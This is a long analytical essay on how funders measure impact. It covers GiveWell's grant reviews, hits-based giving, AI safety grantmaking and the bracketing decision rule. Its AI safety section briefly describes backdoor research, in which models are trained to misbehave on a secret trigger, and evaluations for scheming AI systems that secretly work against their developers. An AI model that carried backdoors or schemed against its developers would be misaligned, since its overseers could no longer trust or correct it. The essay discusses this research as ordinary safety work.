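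The chlorine grant also shows that a project's measured effects can depend on who measures them. In September 2025 GiveWell's *Lookback* on the dispensers concluded that the work had gone well, since Evidence Action had installed about as many as planned. GiveWell lowered its estimate only from 7 to 5 times the value of cash. But a separate study in Kenya had found much less chlorine in people's water than Evidence Action's monitoring had. GiveWell then paid for an independent survey in Uganda and Malawi, which found fewer users than Evidence Action's monitoring had, and decided not to renew the grant of about $65 million.

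GiveWell could discover that mistake because someone can test a household's water for chlorine. A similar mistake in technical assistance could go unnoticed for years. A funder of measurable work can learn when it is wrong and stop, which is a better argument for such work than most of those in Karnofsky's post.

The Tanzanian grants illustrate the problem. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of government clinics with the pneumonia drug in stock rose from 48 to 90 per cent. The government had wanted to increase supplies anyway, so GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) used other medicines as a guide to what would have happened without the help. Between May 2020 and March 2022, the share of clinics stocking the pneumonia drug rose by 10 percentage points. The project looks very successful compared with packs of zinc and rehydration salts, which fell by 10 points, but useless compared with iron and folic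 acid tablets, which rose by 14. GiveWell had not decided in advance which medicine was the right comparison, and it counts this as an error. Its best guess is that the project had 9 times the value of cash, with an even chance that the true figure lies outside the range from 2 to 13.

Another GiveWell *Lookback* (2025) examines grants that funded help for India's national deworming days. In five states, coverage rose from about 55 to 80 per cent of children in the three years after the help began, according to government figures. If the help caused the whole rise, the grants were about 25 times as cost-effective as cash. GiveWell assumed that coverage would have improved somewhat without it, so its best guess was 8 times.

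GiveWell reviewed five technical assistance programmes and concluded that all had broadly met their aims and that it would make the grants again. Such uniform approval warrants some suspicion, because the reviews of better-measured programmes found large errors in both directions. GiveWell spent only a week or two on each programme, and in India the charity's staff sat in on the interviews in which officials praised its work. GiveWell says it is highly uncertain about the verdict.

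The reviews did turn up a benefit that nobody had included. A Tanzanian official said the advisers had also helped the ministry forecast its needs for bed nets and HIV drugs. GiveWell has decided to spend less time on detailed models of such grants and more on checking whether an organisation works well with the government. Elie Hassenfeld, its chief executive, described this as giving up some confidence about cause and effect in exchange for the chance of benefits that outlast the grant.

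### Hits-based giving

By the time GiveWell made most of those grants, Karnofsky had argued for a much bolder approach at Open Philanthropy, which GiveWell set up in 2014 with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy later became independent and is now called Coefficient Giving. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky proposed "hits-based giving", which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. He was willing to support work with a more than 90 per cent chance of failure if the expected value was high enough.

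Suppose each grant has a 10 per cent chance of success, and a success does 30 times as much good as spending the same money on bed nets. The average grant then does three times as much good as bed nets, even though nine out of ten achieve nothing. A donor who can afford only one such grant will probably achieve nothing, while a foundation that makes 22 has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

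The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell a good hits-based funder from a bad one. If a second foundation's grants succeed only 2 per cent of the time, they do less good on average than nets. Yet with 22 grants it has a 36 per cent chance of at least one success, and it will point to that success as proof that its approach works.

One of the successes in the 2016 essay was the contraceptive pill, whose early development depended on money from a single philanthropist, Katharine McCormick. Five years earlier, Karnofsky had used birth control as an example of what research achieves when it keeps to questions that available methods can answer. Both descriptions are partly right, because scientists had good methods for studying hormones, but no one could have calculated the value of McCormick's donations when she made them.

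Karnofsky built a second funder instead of changing GiveWell because, for a high-risk scientific project or a political campaign, an estimate of the good done per dollar would be mostly guesswork. GiveWell's donors also rely on published reasons they can check when they give to strangers' projects. Moskovitz and Tuna, by contrast, could spend decades learning about a subject, hire their own staff and start new organisations. At a 2017 event (Open Philanthropy, 2017), Karnofsky called hits-based giving "in some ways" the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy, but added that it was not the only good kind of giving, even for Moskovitz and Tuna.

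The two approaches still get much of their money from the same source. Coefficient Giving, which also funds work on AI safety, has historically been the largest single donor to the programmes GiveWell recommends. In 2026, it raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion (GiveWell, 2026). Keeping separate budgets means that a speculative project does not have to compete with bed nets on estimated cost-effectiveness. But someone still has to decide how large each budget should be, which requires the comparison that separate budgets were meant to avoid.

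### The political objections

Some critics think GiveWell's approach overlooks politics. Clough (2015), in *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, argued that randomized trials tend to miss a charity's effects on the public services around it. A charity that works alongside the state may reduce the pressure on officials to do their jobs, which leaves the most disadvantaged people, who still depend on the state, with worse services.

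In such a case, a trial could give a badly wrong estimate of a programme's effect. Suppose a charity opens a school and gives half of the local children places by lottery. Test scores for those children rise by 10 points. The parents who used to complain about absent teachers have left the state school, and scores there fall by 4 points. A trial that compares the two groups would show a gain of 14 points, but the average child in the area has gained only 3.

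GiveWell's own reviews suggest that outside help can weaken a public service as well as strengthen it. Helen Keller Intl left two Nigerian states soon after starting work there, because new estimates put them below GiveWell's threshold. GiveWell thinks the sudden exits may have strained relations with local governments, and that the lack of a plan for handing over the work may have contributed to the later fall in vitamin A coverage. In Tanzania, by contrast, the government had taken over all purchasing of the pneumonia drug by 2024.

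Researchers could measure much of the effect that worries Clough by assigning whole districts to a programme and following everyone in them, as Egger, Haushofer and colleagues did with villages and cash transfers in Kenya. As a remedy, Clough wanted donors to consider a broader range of evidence and to support groups that hold governments to account. That is harder to test, because the value of such a group may depend on a single election or court case.

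Effective altruists often reply to critics like Clough that they would gladly fund political work if it proved cost-effective. Political theorists have objected that this offer means less than it seems to, because methods designed for aid do not suit advocacy. A programme that hands out bed nets does much the same thing millions of times, so its past results predict future ones fairly well. A political campaign happens only once, its opponents respond to it, and several groups may claim the credit if it succeeds. A funder who demands the same proof from both kinds of work will reject nearly all political work before considering its merits.

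Hits-based giving largely meets this objection, since it does not require such proof. Another objection concerns democratic equality. A foundation that pays to change a country's laws has influence that ordinary citizens lack, which a calculation of lives saved per dollar leaves out. One can reply that governments already listen to wealthy interests, and that a donor who speaks for poor people may offset that influence. But this depends on whether the donor does speak for them, and the people affected usually have no way to remove a foundation that gets it wrong.

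## Grants for AI safety research and policy

Coefficient Giving, the hits-based funder that grew out of GiveWell, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. The field tries to keep AI systems from causing great unintended harm, and much of its work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers intend.

AI safety funders want to make a catastrophe less likely, but if it never comes, nobody will know which grants helped, whereas a malaria funder can count deaths a few years later. So the most important effect of nearly every AI safety grant goes unassessed. Critics also say that funding has shifted towards projects whose products are easy to check. Their main example is benchmarks, which are sets of tasks used to score AI models.

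### The 2024 figures

In autumn 2024 an outside analyst spent a few hours going through the grant database of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. The analyst found $28 million in grants for technical AI safety so far that year. Evaluations (tests of what models can do) and benchmarks had received 68 per cent, or about $19 million. The remaining $9 million had gone to all other work, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Funding for work other than evaluations had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022.

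The fall in funding for other work is more worrying than the share going to evaluations, because a funder can raise that share by adding money for evaluations without cutting other work. An 80 per cent fall to $9 million implies that other work received about $45 million in 2022.

The analyst used a rough method, sorting most of the grants by name alone, and warned of errors. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that many of the year's grants came from a single call for proposals on evaluations, that two months of the year remained, and that some approved grants were not yet on the website. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for much of the recruitment and training of safety researchers from a separate budget.

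These replies explain the high share better than the fall. The missing grants would have had to include about $36 million for work other than evaluations to cancel out the fall, but the grantmaker called the $28 million only a modest underestimate. However, 2022 may be a poor baseline, because one very large grant can make any year look like a peak.

The share also depends on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field). That is six times the analyst's total, though it covers more kinds of work. The $19 million for evaluations would be about 11 per cent of this larger total, or more if the total includes other evaluation work.

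### A bet on measurement

Even if the 68 per cent figure were accurate, it would not show that Open Philanthropy preferred projects with measurable effects. A benchmark produces measurements, but its effect on safety is very hard to measure because it depends on whether companies and governments act on the scores. The analyst worried that evaluations would show how dangerous systems emerge without stopping anyone from building them. The grantmaker thought that evidence of what models can do and how fast they are improving could persuade people to pay for safeguards.

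Open Philanthropy set out a fuller case in its early 2025 *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations. Experts disagree about how capable AI will become, but they may still agree on "if-then commitments". In these, a developer promises to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as pausing training until it has better safety measures. The promise is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached that level, and Open Philanthropy thought the existing tests were not good enough.

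Applicants had to connect each benchmark to a plausible route to a global catastrophe and show that a high score would mean real ability outside the test. The tasks would probably need to take leading experts days. A funder that only wanted products it could easily check would probably have asked for less. There was also some evidence that people used such tests, since British and American government institutes had tried benchmarks from an earlier Open Philanthropy call on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released.

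The bet could still fail, partly because benchmarks become less useful once models can solve most of the problems in them, so a funder that relies on benchmarks has to keep paying for harder ones. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, first appeared, leading models solved less than 2 per cent of it. By early 2025 one model had solved 25 per cent. By September 2026 models had reached 94 per cent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

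Open Philanthropy gave reasons for wanting measurements, so its funding of benchmarks looks like a deliberate bet. Another funder might choose benchmarks because it can check whether the grantee delivered one, which would be a bias. But the two funders would make much the same grants, so it would be hard to infer the motive from the grants alone.

### What would count as drift

Better evidence of drift would start with each kind of work's share of funding over several years, with every grant classified the same way from its full description. Averaging the shares over two or three years would keep one huge grant from dominating the result.

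The share of grants going to each kind of work can also change because the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a funder receives 100 benchmark proposals and 10 theory proposals of similar quality and size, and accepts a fifth of each. Benchmarks get 20 grants and theory gets 2, so 91 per cent of the grants go to benchmarks even though the funder treated both kinds alike. An outsider would need to see the rejected proposals to tell this apart from a bias towards benchmarks.

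The funder's own ratings would be the best evidence. If its staff thought the neglected work would do more good per dollar but funded other work because it was easier to judge, that would be the streetlight effect. If they thought the neglected work was less promising, any mistake would be in their estimate of its value.

There is little public evidence on whether AI safety funders favour near-term, measurable work. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker who worked on AI policy has written that the organisation turned down or delayed some plausibly good proposals because it had too few staff to assess them. They also estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time on AI safety grantmaking. A shortage of staff time presumably favours proposals that are quick to judge, but the grantmaker did not say which kinds were turned down or delayed.

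Counting published research would not answer the question either. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links to work in the field. Its compilers tried to include early and obscure ideas, but acknowledge that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write a paper about. Such a list would consist mostly of legible work even if researchers spent half their time on less legible work.

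### A high bar for work that is hard to judge

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered a much wider range of technical work, offering about $40 million over five months for research in 21 areas. Only one area had "benchmarks" in its name, although several others involved testing models for particular kinds of misbehaviour. The list also included interpretability, new training methods and mathematical theory, so the call does not seem to be a retreat to benchmarks.

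Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three: new AI designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It advised applicants who were considering several areas to avoid these three. Yet it thought there was an "important and salient possibility" that no existing approach would be enough to align a superintelligent system.

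Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a detailed guide to the same call, gives two kinds of reason for the high bar. The first concerns the research. It cites "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" for the new designs and the conceptual work, and a lack of clear progress for moonshots. The second concerns the reviewers, who "may lack the expertise" to tell useful proposals from misguided ones in all three areas. The main page of the call also acknowledges that the whole list is biased towards areas its reviewers know. These admissions are the best available evidence of a streetlight effect in AI safety grants.

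When a funder shrinks noisy scores toward the average, a reviewer's lack of expertise can greatly raise the score a proposal needs. Suppose conceptual proposals are worth 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the funder supports any proposal it expects to be worth at least 5. If a specialist scores proposals with an error standard deviation of 2, the funder gives the score a weight of 0.8, and a proposal needs 5.75 to pass. If the reviewer doesn't know the field and has an error standard deviation of 8, the weight falls to 0.2, and a proposal needs 17.

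The specialist would approve about 87 per cent of proposals that are really worth 8, and the other reviewer about 13 per cent. Both reviewers reason correctly, but a funder that relies on the second would reject most of the good proposals. That funder needs better reviewers or better evidence, because lowering its threshold for approval would lead it to pay for many bad proposals.

Open Philanthropy was willing to consider planning grants to gather more evidence about moonshots. These grants pay someone for three to six months to develop a proposal, consult advisers and occasionally run a small pilot. Open Philanthropy also funded theoretical work on questions that experiments cannot settle. One of its favourite areas was estimating how often a model will misbehave in ways too rare to find by sampling its answers.

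### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grew to $351 million in 2025, and it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. An outside tally of its public AI safety grants in 2025, with a slightly different scope, came to about $400 million. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion in giving to all causes that year, so roughly a third went to AI safety.

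By the same rough tally, Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the money from the field's main funders in 2025, so a bias in its choices could shape most of AI safety. Its influence may weaken in 2026, when its share is projected to fall to a little over half as the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, give more. Governments also contribute. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, has announced 60 grants from an alignment fund that has brought total support to £27 million.

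Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of Coefficient Giving's 2025 and 2026 grants by topic, so it is unclear whether the 68 per cent has risen or fallen. Individual grants give only a partial picture. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress and created FrontierMath, lists about $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 in *Funders*. That is nearly as much as the analyst found for all technical safety work in 2024. But another grantee received six times as much as Epoch AI, mainly for work that is harder to judge.

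Resolution is a new non-profit with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. According to Manifund (2026), a platform for small AI safety grants, this is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Resolution brings together researchers from UK AISI and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment.

Resolution argues that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Experiments show how a model behaves in a test, but people also need to know how it will behave in situations they can't test. Resolution therefore wants reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. One possible reason would be a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural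 networks, which today's leading models use. Resolution plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. It describes its projects as bets that "could all fail" in substance, since it knows of no single approach that is very likely to work.

The terms of the grant do not appear to require quick results. Resolution gets a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and its need for computing power. Both conditions are easy to check, but neither measures progress in alignment research. They are reasonable if their purpose is to avoid paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use. A condition based on papers or benchmark scores could have pushed researchers towards whatever they could finish soonest, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Still, tying part of the money to hiring gives Resolution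 a reason to hire quickly.

The grant is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that Coefficient Giving won't fund theory. But part of Resolution's case is that theory has become easier to check. AI models can now do serious mathematics, and researchers can use proofs to filter out mistakes. A proof can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe a real AI system. Resolution accepts that its theories will be simplified and will need experiments too.

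Manifund also uses the grant as evidence of its own success. In August 2023 donors working through Manifund gave Timaeus its first $143,000. Manifund now values that stake at $7.6 million, 53 times the original sum and more than the $5.2 million it has budgeted for all grants in this programme so far. Comparing the gain with the whole budget is a fair way to allow for grants that failed. But Manifund is using a later grant from a bigger funder as a proxy for safer AI, and nobody knows how well such grants predict safety. If Coefficient Giving has misjudged Resolution, Manifund's estimate will be wrong for the same reason.

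### Why researchers may choose easier problems

Funders can only choose among the projects researchers propose. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a widely discussed essay, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most people in the field work on problems because they are easy, and neglect the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, even if someone has tampered with the sensors that people use to check on it. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. It is easier to see that Bob has produced something than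 to measure how much his work helps humanity to survive.

This effect could be strong. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of those still working on hard problems give up, compared with a tenth of those on easy ones. After three years, about 12 people are still working on hard problems and 73 on easy ones. An even split has become about six to one in favour of easy problems, although no funder decided that they mattered more.

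Wentworth also thinks that researchers flinch when they see no way to begin on the hard part of a problem, turning to an easier version and justifying it afterwards. This surely happens sometimes, but it is difficult to test. Wentworth expects people who flinch to have an excuse ready, which makes them hard to tell apart from researchers with a good reason for choosing the easier problem.

Wentworth's essay offers a plausible explanation of how alignment research could drift toward easy problems. Wentworth assumes that most of this research is misdirected, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

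A critic who reviewed the essay a year later wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", though the critic agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a problem. Tractable problems allow faster progress and give researchers feedback that lets them find out which of their ideas are wrong.

In research on backdoors, for example, researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger, then test whether safety methods can find or remove the fault. Open Philanthropy describes how some teams made backdoors that survived standard safety training, and others then found ways to catch or remove them. Each side could quickly see whether it had succeeded. But planted faults are again a surrogate, and it is not yet known whether methods that work on them will work on faults that arise by themselves.

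People also disagree about which problems are the easy ones. Debate, Bob's subject in Wentworth's story, is also among the theoretical subjects that Resolution wants to pursue, and Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, has contributed to the theory behind it. Someone who shares Wentworth's view of debate might count part of the $160 million as more money for easy problems.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, who he thinks can see how to approach the hard problems. The reviewer found this misguided and said that Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of people already entering the field. The story of Alice suggests a cheaper remedy. She learned something useful about why her problem is hard, and a funder could pay researchers to write up such failures so that they have something to show for their time.

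### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai worries in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving the visible problems could make things worse. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system until somebody solves it. If they don't notice or understand a problem, which Dai calls illegible, they may allow the release anyway. Legible problems are different from legible work, which is work whose value outsiders can check, but the two often go together because funders also tend to overlook problems that are hard to see.

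Suppose researchers will need ten years to solve a legible problem and twelve to solve an illegible one. If leaders release a powerful system as soon as the legible problem is solved, the illegible one will remain unsolved for two years after the release. If a grant helps researchers solve the legible problem in seven years instead, leaders will release the system three years earlier, and this dangerous period will grow to five years.

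A restricted evaluation would count the grant's three years of progress but not the three extra years of danger. In the earlier model, U is negative and gets worse as A improves. This is worse than failing to count a benefit, because the projects with the best measured results could do the most harm. If a grant instead convinced leaders that the illegible problem was real, they would wait until year 12. This is why Dai thinks making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

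The argument assumes that leaders would wait for solutions. One commenter doubted this because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders in the example were going to release the system in year 8 regardless, solving the legible problem in year 7 would remove one danger without making the release any earlier. One contract is little evidence of how leaders would treat a system they thought could cause a catastrophe, but Dai offers no evidence that they would wait.

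Dai also discusses an objection, based on the views of alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a legible problem may be a necessary step towards solving an illegible one. For example, learning to train today's models with human feedback may build the skills needed to align much more capable ones. Dai's answer is to look for problems that are even less legible and might be safer to work on.

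Another difficulty is that a problem may be illegible because it isn't important. The commenter who raised the Pentagon contract asked for examples and warned that the argument could draw scarce talent away from urgent work. Dai later listed problems after years of trying to explain them, and some had become more widely understood. The list helps, but it can't show how often obscure problems turn out to be important.

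Dai's argument supports funding some evaluations. According to Manifund, Apollo Research built the first experimental evaluations for scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers' aims. Such a test can make an obscure danger visible to people who would never read a theoretical paper about it, and Dai values this kind of work most. But if Dai is right, it could be harmful to fund a method that only improves a model's score on a danger everyone already recognises. A grant database might list both projects under "evaluations and benchmarks".

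### Research and political advocacy

The former head of an American advocacy group has a different complaint about AI governance, the work on laws, company rules and international agreements. This critic argues that funders pay for too much research and too little lobbying, and estimates that the field has three researchers for every advocate in the United States, while funders' own teams have four people with a research outlook for every political advocate. The critic says that about a dozen good policy ideas already exist but need someone to turn them into bills and find votes.

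Nobody knows the right ratio, so a three-to-one ratio does not show that advocates are too scarce. The critic also has an obvious interest in more money for advocacy. But if good proposals really are unused, another advocate would probably do more than another researcher. The case would be stronger with evidence that the proposals failed for lack of advocates and not because legislators opposed them.

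A preference for measurable effects is also an unlikely explanation for the imbalance. A policy paper's effect on the risk of catastrophe is at least as hard to measure as the effect of a meeting with a senator. The critic thinks grantmakers favour research because many of them used to do it and find it easier to appreciate. This is more like Open Philanthropy's admission that it favoured technical areas its reviewers knew. Both explanations concern whether a particular reviewer can judge the work. Donors may also contribute to the imbalance. The former Coefficient Giving grantmaker says they sometimes have firm preferences that rule out grants their staff would like to make.

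Unlike Natsios, who thought that measurement had driven out the most valuable aid, this critic wants more formal scoring. The critic once helped to run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised. With written criteria, AI safety funders would have to state what they value, and would find it harder to choose a project simply because they like the people. But the criteria could also create the bias the funders are accused of, because bills and citations are easier to score than a change in how officials think. The critic partly allows for this by proposing that grantmakers be able to overrule the score if they explain why.

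Individual donors face the same difficulty with fewer staff to help them. The Berlin think tank Future Matters surveyed 22 major donors who were "earning to give", or taking well-paid work to donate much of the income. Thirteen could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Those thirteen included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies, so knowing the technology well does not seem to be enough to judge this work.

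The sample is so small that, even if the 22 were a random selection of such donors, the true share could be anywhere from about 36 to 79 per cent. The figure also measures doubt about results, and a donor in doubt may still give, perhaps by relying on a fund's judgement. So the survey does not show that governance work loses money because its effects are hard to see, only that many donors could not recognise success if it happened. One adviser to such donors suggests agreeing on targets with a group before funding it.

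## A decision rule that sets unpredictable effects aside

The donors who could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything could have given to something better understood, such as bed nets. But some philosophers argue that nobody knows whether even bed nets do more good than harm overall. A child who survives malaria may grow up to have children, and a larger population might speed up economic growth or use up scarce resources. If these later effects matter far more than the life saved, and nobody can predict whether they will be good or bad on balance, the donor does not know whether the donation does more good than harm, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

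The funders in the earlier cases left effects out from habit, or because they lacked the means to assess them. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) defends leaving some effects out as a matter of principle. Under its rule, called bracketing, a donor bases the decision only on the beneficiaries for whom the options can be compared.

### A bed net or a wish

Their main example comes from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor chooses between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. In the paper's invented figures, the malaria donation does 10 units of good for one child and the wish does 1 unit for another. A third beneficiary represents future generations, who gain 50 units if the world's resources last and lose 100 if they run out.

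If the donor pays for the wish, resources have a 30 per cent chance of running out, and the total expected value is 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. For the malaria donation, Kollin and colleagues suppose that the evidence is too poor to support a single probability, so they use a range from 30 to 80 per cent. The total expected value is then 15 at 30 per cent and −60 at 80 per cent.

They call one option better only if it does at least as well as the other at every probability in the range, and better at one or more. The malaria donation beats the wish at 30 per cent and loses to it at 80 per cent, so the donor can't rank them. A donor who used one probability could rank them, but the paper argues that any single figure would be arbitrary. (A funder who could not decide between the two priors in the shrinkage example would be stuck in the same way, since one favoured Project M and the other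 Project H.)

Under bracketing, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear, meaning groups where adding anyone else would make it unclear. According to Kollin and colleagues, the only such group here is the two children. The malaria donation is better for them by 10 to 1, so the donor should choose it.

The published figures don't quite produce that result. In them, the malaria donation never makes resources less likely to run out than the wish does, so future generations can only lose from the donation. The comparison is therefore clear for them too, and it favours the wish. Future generations and the child who wants the wish then form another largest group, and the rule makes no recommendation when the largest groups disagree.

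The example works if the range starts at 20 per cent, because the malaria donation might then reduce the risk. Changing the lower end of the range has these effects:

| Chance of resources running out after the malaria donation | Total value of the malaria donation | Total value of the wish | Bracketing recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80% | −60 to 30 | 6 | Malaria donation |
| 30 to 80% | −60 to 15 | 6 | Neither |
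| 40 to 80% | −60 to 0 | 6 | Wish |

An evaluation that counted only the two children would always choose the malaria donation. Bracketing sometimes chooses differently, because it follows the total whenever the total gives a clear answer, as in the last row.

The table also shows a weakness in the rule, since its recommendation depends on the lowest probability the donor is willing to consider, which nobody can measure. In an essay that shared second place in a competition about cluelessness, Magnus Vinding similarly objected that one extreme probability should not overturn a comparison on which all the others agree (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*).

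One of Vinding's alternatives divides the difference between the ranges' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. In the first row, the malaria donation has a midpoint of −15 and a half-width of 45, while the wish is fixed at 6. The wish therefore leads by 21 / 45, or about 0.47, although bracketing recommends the malaria donation. But the midpoint also depends on where the range ends, so this method makes the change more gradual while leaving the range just as arbitrary.

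### Which effects still count

Bracketing sorts beneficiaries rather than effects, so it doesn't limit a donor to counting direct or measured results. If the comparison includes a child, it includes everything the donor expects to happen to that child. This would include the harm if free nets led the local clinic to close and the child later fell ill. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that also shared second place, stresses that a person's whole prospect counts, including indirect and long-term effects.

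Nobody needs to have measured those effects either. If a funder has good reason to think that ministry reform would leave the patients of one district better off, that benefit counts even without a trial. But a precisely measured benefit can be excluded from the comparison if the project might also harm the same people in ways nobody can weigh.

Effects that can't be assessed separately can also be assessable together. Suppose plan A does 1 unit of good for village X and 10 units for either Y or Z, depending on which road a storm closes. Nobody can say how likely the storm is to close either road. Plan B does nothing for X but does 20 units of good for whichever of Y and Z plan A doesn't reach. Nobody can say which plan is better for Y alone or for Z alone, but the two villages together get 20 units from plan B and 10 from plan A whatever the storm does. Under bracketing, we therefore count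 all three villages and choose plan B, which does 20 units of good in total, compared with 11 for plan A.

An evaluator who dropped every village with an unclear result would keep only X and choose plan A. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* defends that choice because only people in X could clearly object to not getting the other plan. But plan A does 9 units less good than plan B in every case, which is a lot of good to give up to avoid one objection. Kollin and colleagues reject this version of the rule for that reason.

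### Whether favouring near-term causes is a bias

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours near-term causes because people generally know less about the far future. They don't discount benefits for coming later, and they accept that some near-term effects are harder to predict than some distant ones. The preference for near-term causes therefore depends on how much people actually know about the effects.

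Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who think the far future matters most, doubt that people are ignorant enough about it for bracketing to set it aside. They say no reasonable range of probabilities would include one at which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right that such work clearly does the most good in total, bracketing would recommend it too.

Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident, because efforts to prevent catastrophes can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. These examples show that harm is possible, but not that it is likely enough to make the overall effect unclear. A donor would have to judge that separately for each project.

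The restricted evaluation of Projects M and H was wrong because it chose the project with the lower total. That standard does not apply here if the donor is clueless. If the options cannot be ranked by their expected totals, nobody can show that choosing the nearer benefit gives up value. Kollin and colleagues also present bracketing as a theory of what people ought to do, not as a quick way to find the option with the highest total.

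A critic who rejects the premise can still make the charge. Someone who is confident that resources have a 50 per cent chance of running out after the malaria donation would value the donation at −15. To that person, a donor who uses the range from 20 to 80 per cent and follows bracketing loses 21 units of value by not choosing the wish. The dispute is then about whether the 50 per cent estimate is justified or arbitrary.

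Bracketing has more difficulty meeting another standard, impartiality, which requires a good reason for leaving out the people it leaves out. Whether it has one depends on what it treats as a beneficiary. A donation can change which people meet and have children, so the people alive in 200 years may differ depending on which charity gets the money. Some will have good lives only if the donor buys nets, so they clearly benefit from the nets. Others will have good lives only if the donor pays for the wish. Adding one or the other of these sets of people to the two children can produce two largest groups, one that benefits more from the nets and one that benefits more from the wish, and then bracketing recommends nothing.

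Kollin and colleagues suggest treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries instead. Someone will probably live in a given town in 2226 whichever charity gets the money, and nobody knows which donation would make life there better, so the rule leaves the town out of the comparison. The rule then recommends buying nets again. But a region has no welfare of its own, and it is hard to see why a donor should care about regions rather than the people in them.

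Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper, shares this doubt. In comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, DiGiovanni was pessimistic that the versions of bracketing with the best moral justification will guide action. DiGiovanni's example was the malaria donation, which seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. In a comment under *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), the competition notice, DiGiovanni added that the known versions either exclude some beneficiaries for weak reasons or give no guidance. This is a serious problem for defending near-term giving with bracketing, because the recommendation may come from a convenient choice of beneficiary.

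DiGiovanni had also questioned how strong a reason to act a bracketed recommendation gives, since the effects left out still matter. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* answers with a case in which an act saves a life and also has a 50 per cent chance each of doing enormous good and equally enormous harm. Most people would think the life saved was still a strong reason to act, although the other effects matter far more. This is a fair reply, but the odds in this case are known, so the donor can work out that the large effects cancel on average, which a clueless donor can't do.

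### Effects that nobody paid to study

Bracketing takes the donor's range of probabilities as given, regardless of why it is so wide. An essay listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) objects that some ignorance is "structured", meaning that people lack knowledge because nobody funded the research or because institutions discouraged the question. A donor who sets aside effects that are unpredictable for these reasons lets earlier funding decisions determine whose interests count.

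The essay's example is the welfare of decapods, such as crabs and lobsters. Researchers have good evidence that boiling them alive causes severe suffering, and have compared ways of stunning them first. They know less about what the animals need to live well or how else they could be farmed. The essay attributes this gap partly to a preference for questions that suit the existing industry. A donor who sets aside whatever researchers have not studied would therefore fund stunning and might never consider whether storage or transport causes more suffering.

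The essay proposes an audit before any bracketing. The donor would ask why some things are known and others are not, and would set aside only the uncertainty that remains after reasonable investigation. The donor would reconsider the decision if new evidence emerged.

The objection resembles Ravallion's complaint about development economics. A donor using bracketing might find health programmes easier to compare than transport projects partly because researchers chose to evaluate health programmes far more often.

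But knowing why an effect is unknown does not make it easier to predict. A donor who must choose today between stunning equipment and a change in transport can't use a study that nobody has done. The audit is more useful for deciding what to study next. In the first row of the table, for instance, research that narrowed the range from 20–80 per cent to 50–70 per cent would change the recommendation from the malaria donation to the wish.

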